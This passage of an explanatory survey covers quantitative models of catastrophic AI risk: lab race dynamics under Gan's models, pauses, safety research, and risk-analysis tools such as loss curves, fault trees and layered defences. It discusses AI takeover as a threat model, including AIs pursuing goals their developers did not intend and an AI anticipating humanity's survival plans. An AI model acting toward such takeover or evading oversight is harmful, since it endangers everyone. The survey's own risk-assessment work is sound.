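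If safety research produces no knowledge, *S* stays at 0. Slowing down then leaves transition risk unchanged and only lengthens exposure to state risk, so the value of a month of delay is negative at every speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which a government cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of compute and raises safety research to 25 percent, stretching the takeoff to 30 months. This policy raises the catastrophe probability from 75 to about 80 percent if safety research is useless, but lowers it to about 16 percent if safety research has its fitted productivity.

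An early pause is an exception, because a 12-month pause at the very start lowers the probability by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research is useless. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later gets through the most dangerous levels faster. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk instead. If transition risk is convex, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner, catching up could add danger even after an early pause.

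### How fast the labs go

Each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, so it can't respond when a rival stops, as firms can in Fudenberg and Koh's games. The labs' hazards add up, which is equivalent to the rule of independent risks. Each lab maximises

*e*^(−*H*) × *e*^(−*rT*) × (*B* + Π*p*)

*H* is the cumulative hazard from all the labs, *T* is the month in which the lab finishes, and *r* is a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month. *B* is the lab's value without commercial leadership, Π (capital pi) is the prize for leadership, and *p* is the lab's chance of winning it. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*^κ, where κ (kappa) is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies them by about 2.5.

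Suppose one of *N* equal labs takes a month longer. It causes only 1/*N* of the total hazard, so the hazard falls by 1/*N* of the value of a month, *V*. The lab loses *r* through discounting and κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* through worse odds of winning, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, here one half. It gains from the delay only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

With three labs, the right-hand side is about 8.3 percent. If every lab takes a month longer, the hazard falls by the full *V* and no lab's odds of winning change, so the labs gain as a group whenever *V* is at least *r*, or 0.25 percent.

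Two forces separate these thresholds, the contest for the prize and what Gan calls the hazard externality. The externality arises because a lab that slows down makes all the labs' businesses safer but counts only the benefit to its own. The table shows what happens without each force. The 37 months come from Gan's formula for finishing dates.

| | Smallest *V* that justifies delay | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
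|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest but no hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality but no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | Limit applies first | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is an input rather than a prediction, because Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research and finish in 18 months. The model shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce that speed, but gives no evidence that the real contest is that strong.

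The 69-month result also depends on favourable assumptions. Under the common rule the labs do almost no capability research, and they finish only because total compute grows nearly 3,000-fold in the meantime. The labs' payoffs leave out customer revenue during the takeoff, so the labs lose very little by waiting.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Racing raises the catastrophe probability by 69 percentage points compared with the common rule. Ending the contest first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. But if the hazard externality is ended first, the probability falls to 33 percent, and ending the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap.

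The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, so removing either one also weakens the other. A lab that counts a third of the benefit of waiting needs *V* to be three times as high before it will wait, which triples the effect of the contest from 2.5 to 7.5 percent a month. Neither order is more correct, and Gan also reports the average.

| Contest's share of the gap | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
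|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk, the hazard externality accounts for more of the gap on average. This affects which of Tan's two remedies looks more promising, because sharing the prize would weaken the contest, while liability would reduce the externality.

No value of κ fits the assumed speed if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, because at such low risk discounting and the hazard externality alone would push labs past a 50 percent research share. Someone who accepts the survey medians of 5 to 10 percent as the full-speed risk therefore doesn't need a contest to explain the race, although a full-speed takeoff should be riskier than the average future those surveys cover. The fit also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, and the AI Futures Project's median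 forecasts, as cited by Gan, range from 9 to 18 months.

### More safety research, more speed

Gan next raises every lab's safety share and lets the labs choose their speed again.

| Compute for safety research | Racing labs' research share | Catastrophe probability, racing | Catastrophe probability, common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

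Multiplying safety research by five lowers the racing risk only to 53.6 percent, partly because the labs speed up. When more is known about safety, waiting another month removes less danger, but the prize is worth as much as before. If the labs had kept their research share at 50 percent, Gan's equations would give a catastrophe probability of about 46 percent, so the extra speed cancels about a quarter of the improvement. Most of the remaining risk would exist even without the extra speed, because safety research has diminishing returns and the takeoff is still short.

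The calculation may exaggerate how much real labs would speed up. The modeled labs put 25 percent of their compute into safety and 75 percent into capability research, which leaves none for serving customers. They accept this only because the model leaves out their revenue.

Gan applies the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls and independent audits but no limit on speed. In the model, such measures can lower the risk by improving safety work, but each lab still gains as much from going faster. The model doesn't measure how well the audits would work.

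Timing also affects how much safety research achieves. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a single regulated lab that can't speed up. If the lab moves compute from customers to safety research, raising safety's share from 5 to 14.8 percent throughout the takeoff, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If it concentrates the safety research early, with the same total loss to customers, the probability falls to 51 percent. Early research helps more because its results are available before nearly all the danger arrives, and because customers lose less while compute is scarce and the AI is weaker.

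### Restraint by one lab and open source

If one lab slows to the common rule's research share of 0.06 percent, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. This lowers the catastrophe probability to 57 percent, achieving about a quarter of the improvement from binding all three labs to the rule. A voluntary promise by all the labs wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

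Open source works better in its ideal form, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs then advance together, so none can gain a lead by doing more research. Research by any lab brings forward the finishing date and changes the hazard for every lab in the same proportion. Each lab therefore weighs the whole change in hazard against its own discounting, and slows to the same pace as under the common rule.

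Real publication would fall short of this. A delay before release gives the publishing lab a head start, and labs have a reason to race again if research stays private. Foreign rivals could also use the findings. Gan's hazard represents AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, so the result doesn't account for people who might misuse published methods.

### If a catastrophe doesn't destroy every lab

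The model assumes that a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. Two calculations that aren't in Gan's paper show how much the results depend on this assumption.

Suppose first that a catastrophe leaves every lab with a tenth of its value. At racing speed the chance of survival is 25 percent, so a lab expects to keep 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325 of its value. A small cut in *H* now raises this expected value by a percentage only 69 percent as large as when the loss was total. The smallest *V* that justifies delay therefore rises from 8.3 to about 11.9 percent. As in the 2013 race model, a milder disaster makes developers less careful, and the labs increase their research share to the maximum of 95 percent. The catastrophe probability rises from 75 to 81 percent, while the labs' expected loss falls slightly, from 75 to 73 percent of their value.

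Suppose a catastrophe destroys only the lab that causes it and doesn't affect its rivals' value or odds. The race doesn't change, because a rival's danger reduces a lab's expected payoff by the same proportion whatever speed the lab chooses. The chance of at least one catastrophe is still 75 percent, but each lab's own chance of being destroyed is only 37 percent. Under the best common rule, the labs now take 55 months instead of 69 and accept a 12 percent risk instead of 6 percent. Neither version of the rule counts losses outside the industry.

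### If danger continues after the takeoff

Gan stops counting danger when the takeoff ends. This could be reasonable if an expert-level AI that is still under control helps align its successors, but state risk could persist.

The companion papers include a version in which state risk starts at its level at completion and falls as safety research continues. The next table applies this version to three speeds from the main model, assuming the labs and the rule don't adjust.

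| | Danger ends at completion | Danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| Racing, 18 months | 75% | Over 99.9% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 47% | 96% |
| Common rule, 69 months | 6% | 14% |

Racing labs finish with a hazard rate of 0.6 a month, which falls by only about 8 percent each month. The slowest path ends with so much safety knowledge that little danger remains. In practice, labs that expected continued danger would have a reason to slow down, so the true effect on a race would be somewhat smaller.

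A rule can be the best available even when its estimated risk is far too low. In the paper on allocating compute, Gan compares fixed rules under 13 assumptions about how safety research works, with a limit on how much customers can lose. In the ten cases where safety work doesn't also advance capability, a regulator who doesn't know which assumption is correct can choose a rule within 0.15 percentage points of the best on the list. But that rule leaves a catastrophe probability of 99.25 percent if danger continues, compared with about 58 percent if it ends.

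### If safety research is less productive

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines uncertainty about σ. Gan compares two policies that would each delay the takeoff by at most 12 months at the fitted productivity. One fixes the shares of compute at 7.7 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety. The other caps the total hazard at 4.9 percent a month, and labs slow down as much as needed to stay below it. The catastrophe probability at full speed is 75 percent in every row of the table.

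| Productivity of safety research | Probability with fixed shares | Probability with hazard cap | Longest delay with hazard cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 16% | 64.5% | 12 months |
| Half | 40% | 82% | 25 months |
| A quarter | 60% | 95% | 52 months |

Fixed shares keep the delay at 12 months but leave the risk uncertain. When safety research is weak, the cap makes labs wait so long that even a low monthly hazard adds up to more danger than going at full speed. We can't tell from the 75 percent starting risk which row applies.

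A government might want to guarantee both the cap and the 12-month limit on delay. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state risk would be 57 times the cap, so *S* has to reach at least ln 57, or about 4.05. A lab that put all its compute into safety research would need 17.2 months to reach that at the fitted productivity, and it has 30 months in total. If productivity is below 57 percent of the fitted value, no policy can guarantee both.

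At 69 percent or more, one policy can. Labs spend a year only on safety research, then develop AI on the original schedule while putting all their spare compute into safety. At 69 percent, this leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, but customers receive nothing for 30 months. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work. The 57 and 69 percent limits are the same for full-speed risks of 75, 25, 10 and 5 percent, provided the government tightens the cap in proportion. For this decision, evidence about how well safety research works is more useful than a better estimate of the full-speed risk.

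### A rival abroad

The 12-month limit represents the time a foreign rival would need to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a rival country that starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. A purely domestic rule therefore couldn't extend the takeoff to 69 months without losing the lead, and 47 percent is a more realistic figure for such a rule than 6 percent.

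Slowing the leader can increase global danger if the rival keeps racing. In Gan's calibration, a monthly risk cap lowers the probability that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe but raises the global probability of one. The cap slows the leader late in the takeoff, which lets the rival catch up when both have highly capable systems.

A joint pause avoids this problem, but it gets harder to maintain over time. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the time a cheating rival would need to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.7 months after two years. The leader then has less time to respond, and both countries have to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, the pause is worth this expense to both countries only through month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8.

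## Richer descriptions from risk analysis: scenarios, consequences and layers of defence

Gan's models add up the danger of one event, an irreversible AI takeover. Engineers who assess nuclear power plants instead start with a list of different accidents. The definition of risk behind this practice comes from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). The nuclear industry and its US regulator in particular have used this definition, according to the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*.

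An analyst asks what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers for each scenario form a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*), where *s* describes the scenario, *p* is its probability and *x* is the damage. Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the whole set of triplets. They reject the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it assigns the same risk to an unlikely disaster and a likely nuisance whenever the two products are equal.

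### Loss curves

To turn the list into a curve, an analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and works out, for each level of damage, the total probability of scenarios at least that bad. The curve starts at the probability of any damage and ends at the maximum possible damage. A catastrophe probability is a single point on the curve, its height at whatever level of damage the modeller calls a catastrophe.

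The next table compares two imaginary AI programmes. A disaster under either programme kills 1 million people, 1 billion people or all 8 billion.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least 1 million deaths | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of at least 1 billion deaths | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Chance that everyone dies | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Expected deaths | 28 million | 28 million |

The programmes have the same chance of any catastrophe and the same expected number of deaths. Jones's planner, who adds up individual lives, would be indifferent between them. Someone who cares about future generations should prefer A, which is a third as likely to cause extinction, and a government that mainly wants to avoid a billion deaths should prefer B.

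When two curves cross like this, neither risk is bigger overall. Kaplan and Garrick accept that a utility function can reduce each curve to one number, as in the equivalence argument for models of two rival states, but they warn that this discards much of the information. They would rather show decision-makers both curves and ask whether the difference is worth the extra cost.

An analyst can also track several kinds of damage at once. Kaplan and Garrick do this for a train carrying spent nuclear fuel, giving the probability that at least a certain number of people receive at least a certain dose of radiation. A similar table for AI could have the developer's losses on one axis and everyone else's on the other, separating private harm from shared harm. Another could show deaths against the years needed to recover.

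### When the probability is itself uncertain

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, how often something would happen over many repetitions, from probability, a degree of belief. An analyst who doesn't know the frequency of each accident draws a family of curves instead of one. For example, the analyst might be 90 percent confident that the true frequency is on or below a particular curve.

This uncertainty doesn't change the chance of disaster in a single launch, but it does change the chance over repeated launches. Suppose companies plan 20 launches. If each is known to have a 10 percent chance of disaster, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disaster is 88 percent. Now suppose the frequency of disaster is equally likely to be 1 or 19 percent per launch, and nobody knows which. The chance of disaster at the first launch is still 10 percent. Over 20 launches, it is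 18 percent if the frequency is low and 99 percent if it is high, for an average of 58 percent. Companies could also learn from the early launches which frequency was correct, and stop if it was the higher one.

### Starting, spreading and finishing

Loss curves show how bad a disaster could be but not where people could stop it. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three phases. A catastrophe has to start, then reach a global scale, and then kill everyone or prevent the survivors from ever recovering. The probability of extinction from a given danger is therefore

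*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that the catastrophe starts, *g* is the chance that it becomes global if it starts, and *e* is the chance that it ends in extinction if it becomes global. Prevention lowers *c*, response lowers *g*, and resilience, meaning people's ability to survive and rebuild, lowers *e*.

Halving any of the three factors halves *p*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how many times a budget could halve each factor, not how many percentage points it could cut from it. The table gives an invented example in which AI might help someone design a deadly virus, and a government can afford only one new measure. In this example, a contained catastrophe would kill 1 million people, a global one with survivors 2 billion, and extinction 8 billion.

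| Measure | *c* | *g* | *e* | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 10% | 1% | 260 million |
| Stricter control of access to the AI | 15% | 50% | 10% | 0.75% | 195 million |
| Faster vaccine production | 20% | 40% | 10% | 0.8% | 208 million |
| Stocked shelters | 20% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 230 million |

Shelters are the best investment against extinction, although they don't prevent any outbreaks. Vaccine production lowers the factor it acts on by the most percentage points, but it lowers the chance of extinction the least. Access control is the best choice for minimising deaths, because it also prevents global catastrophes that leave survivors.

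A larger budget is usually best spread across all three layers, because the cheapest improvements to each one run out. Suppose the first halving of any layer's failure probability costs 1 unit, and each further halving costs twice as much as the one before. Spending 3 units on one layer then halves its failure probability twice, which cuts the overall risk to a quarter, while spending 1 unit on each layer cuts it to an eighth.

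Sometimes one layer of defence is unlikely to work. If a large asteroid strikes the Earth, people could do little to keep the damage from becoming global, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and storing food. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that an AI deliberately trying to kill everyone might anticipate people's plans for survival. Shelters that protect people from a virus could fail against such an AI, so prevention and response would deserve more of the budget.

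The safety level in a race model covers mostly prevention. A developer that spends months testing its system lowers *c* but falls behind its rivals, whereas a government can build vaccine factories without slowing any developer down. But response and resilience make disasters milder, which can make developers less careful in the partial-loss version of the 2013 race. If shelters halved *e* and developers let *c* double to 40 percent in response, the chance of extinction would return to 1 percent and a catastrophe would be twice as likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out interactions between layers.

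### Tracing the routes to harm

To estimate factors like these, analysts break an accident into smaller events, an approach called probabilistic risk assessment. In a fault tree, they start with the disaster and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In an event tree, they start with one failure and trace its possible consequences. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of both methods to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure.

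*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) was an early attempt to apply fault trees to AI. The structure of a fault tree can matter as much as the numbers in it. If a disaster requires two independent failures, each with a 10 percent chance, its probability is 1 percent, but if either failure is enough, the probability rises to 19 percent.

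Fault trees work best when engineers know in advance how a machine can fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose AI system. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, therefore search for hazards by going through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace routes forwards from the system to possible harm and backwards from harm to the system. To estimate how likely a scenario is, they can multiply

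P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

For example, multiplying chances of 50, 10 and 2 percent gives 0.1 percent. Assessors place the result in a broad band because nobody could defend an exact figure. They rate severity separately, from marginal to globally catastrophic, so a likely small harm and an unlikely enormous one stay distinct.

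### A ransomware attack, step by step

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, use narrower scenarios and more numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider danger.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for a world without useful AI.
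4. Choose evidence of what AI can do, such as scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if AI reached a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by computer, drawing thousands of random values from the experts' ranges, to get a spread of possible losses.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one scenario, criminals break into a small company through software that faces the internet, then steal its data and encrypt its files to demand a ransom. The expected yearly damage is

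number of criminal groups × attacks per group × chance of success × damage per successful attack

An attack succeeds only if every step in it succeeds. As an invented example, suppose 100 groups each attack 20 companies a year, and each success costs the victim $500,000. If an attack has four steps, each with a 40 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have worked, it succeeds 2.6 percent of the time, and the yearly damage is about $26 million. If AI raises each step's chance to 50 percent, attacks succeed 6.3 percent of the time and the damage rises to about $63 million. If AI also attracts 20 percent more groups, the damage reaches $75 million. Defenders can use the same calculation to see what each measure would achieve, since halving the chance of any one step halves the damage.

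For the real scenario, nine cybersecurity experts estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. Each gave 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and revised them after a discussion. This process takes weeks or months, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had a language model play five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower, and the humans' figure for the overall increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the model's.

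The AI systems available in October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The language model's explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. However, the language model's ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates, so they left out some rare and very damaging attacks, which lowered the average. Part of the apparent reduction therefore came from the estimation method rather than from AI.

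Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions yet. The form of their result still improves on a single probability, because it gives the chance of losses above any chosen amount. Regulators could set a maximum chance for each amount, much as US aviation rules require failures that prevent safe flight to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. But the model measures all harm in dollars and doesn't separate harm that people can repair from harm they can't. For example, a company can restore encrypted files from a backup but can't recall stolen data once criminals have published it.

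### Four ways to survive

Instead of listing ways for AI to cause harm, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, list ways for humanity to survive over the next few thousand years:

- Technical plateau: building extremely powerful AI proves too difficult.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
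- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that has such goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes fail. To estimate the probability of doom, Cappelen and colleagues multiply together the chances that each route fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table shows the chance of success that several imaginary people give to each route.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
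|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Disagreements about each route multiply, so the pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to the chances of survival, which differ only about threefold. Cappelen and colleagues argue that every route faces serious obstacles and that the probability of doom is at least 5 percent. Even someone who gives the two plateaus an 80 percent chance of saving humanity needs 75 percent confidence in alignment and oversight together to bring the probability of doom down to 5 percent.

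That conclusion depends on the chances assigned to each route, which the paper supports with general arguments rather than data. It also depends on the list being complete. A fifth route with a 50 percent chance of success would halve the moderate optimist's figure to about 3 percent.

As with Growiec and Prettner's tree, the same total probability can describe very different futures. The moderate optimist puts doom at 6.25 percent and thinks powerful AI has a 25 percent chance of arriving. Someone who was certain it would arrive, but gave alignment and oversight each a 75 percent chance of working, would reach the same figure. That figure also combines extinction, a drastic fall in population and a loss of people's ability to direct their own lives.

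### When safeguards fail together

The survival calculation allows for dependence between the routes, because the chance given for each route is conditional on the earlier routes having failed. But someone who estimates each route separately and then multiplies the results can get a very different answer.

Suppose AI may turn out to be easy or hard to control, and both are equally likely. To keep the example simple, suppose this affects all four routes. Each fails with probability 20 percent in the easy case and 80 percent in the hard case, so each has an average failure rate of 50 percent. The chance that all four fail is then

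½ × 0.2⁴ + ½ × 0.8⁴ = 0.206

or about 21 percent, more than three times the 6.25 percent for independent routes. By the time three routes have failed, the world is almost certainly the hard one, and the chance that oversight fails as well is 79 percent. If all the routes always succeeded or failed together, the chance of doom would be 50 percent.

Dependence also makes extra safeguards less valuable. A fifth independent route with the same average failure rate would halve the risk, but in the example with easy and hard cases, it would lower the risk only from 21 to 16 percent.

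Some events could weaken several defences at once. Cappelen and colleagues point out that an AI in conflict with humanity would be harder both to align and to oversee. A regional war could also weaken several defences by making governments less willing to cooperate. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights there, and the congestion stopped controllers from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

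Success in one layer can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the disaster never happens, nobody bans further research, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040. In the table above, raising the chance that oversight succeeds from 40 to 50 percent lowers the alignment fan's probability of doom from 21.6 to 18 percent. But if having fewer accidents also lowers the chance of a ban from 20 to 4 percent, the probability of doom returns to 21.6 percent.

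This isn't a good reason to let accidents happen, since they are harmful in themselves and may not lead to a ban. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal. Cappelen and colleagues suggest preparing to use any accidents that occur to build support for a ban.

### What the extra detail costs

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to list unsolved problems in AI risk modelling. One is that the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of quantities. Five quantities have 10 possible pairwise connections, and ten have 45. Most models assume the quantities are independent to avoid estimating these connections, but an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Murray and colleagues avoid part of the problem by asking for each step's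 chance of success given that the previous step succeeded.

More detail can also create a false impression of accuracy. Kaplan and Garrick would answer that people need probabilities precisely when they lack data. A single catastrophe probability depends on the same unknown quantities, so leaving them out doesn't remove the uncertainty. But 50 guesses aren't necessarily better than one. Experts at the workshop doubted that current data could support very detailed models. Broad bands are one compromise. An analyst can also vary each quantity to see which ones affect the result, then simplify the rest.

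A list of scenarios will always leave some out. Jackson and colleagues therefore regard many current estimates as lower bounds, which are useful for choosing between safety measures but not for proving that a system is safe. Kaplan and Garrick recommend adding an "other" category and estimating its probability from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. For AI, this evidence is weak. Someone who initially considered every frequency of unlisted disasters equally likely would, after 20 launches without one, still give the next launch a 1 in 22 chance of causing one. Lowering that chance to 1 in 1,000 would take 998 launches without an unlisted disaster, and even those would be a poor guide to a much more capable system. Kaplan and Garrick also argue that any alternative to a project has unlisted scenarios of its own, so an incomplete list isn't by itself a reason to reject the project.

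Insurers can check flood models against past floods, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check these models against. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several different models and comparing them. Two models might give different estimates of yearly damage but show the same safety measure preventing the most, and that could be enough to choose that measure. Such agreement is less reassuring if the models share a mistaken assumption.

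Detailed scenarios are also hard to combine with models of competition. Most describe a fixed attack against fixed defences, whereas real attackers and defenders respond to each other. Race models include such responses but stay solvable by giving each developer very few choices. If five developers each choose one of five safety levels, there are 3,125 combinations. If each chooses one of five levels for prevention, response and resilience separately, there are about 30 billion. Computers can find equilibria without checking every combination, but it becomes hard to see which assumption produced the answer.

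A modeller can instead add one feature to a game at a time, such as the value left after a disaster in the 2013 race model. They could use scenario analysis to estimate that value realistically without including every scenario in the game.
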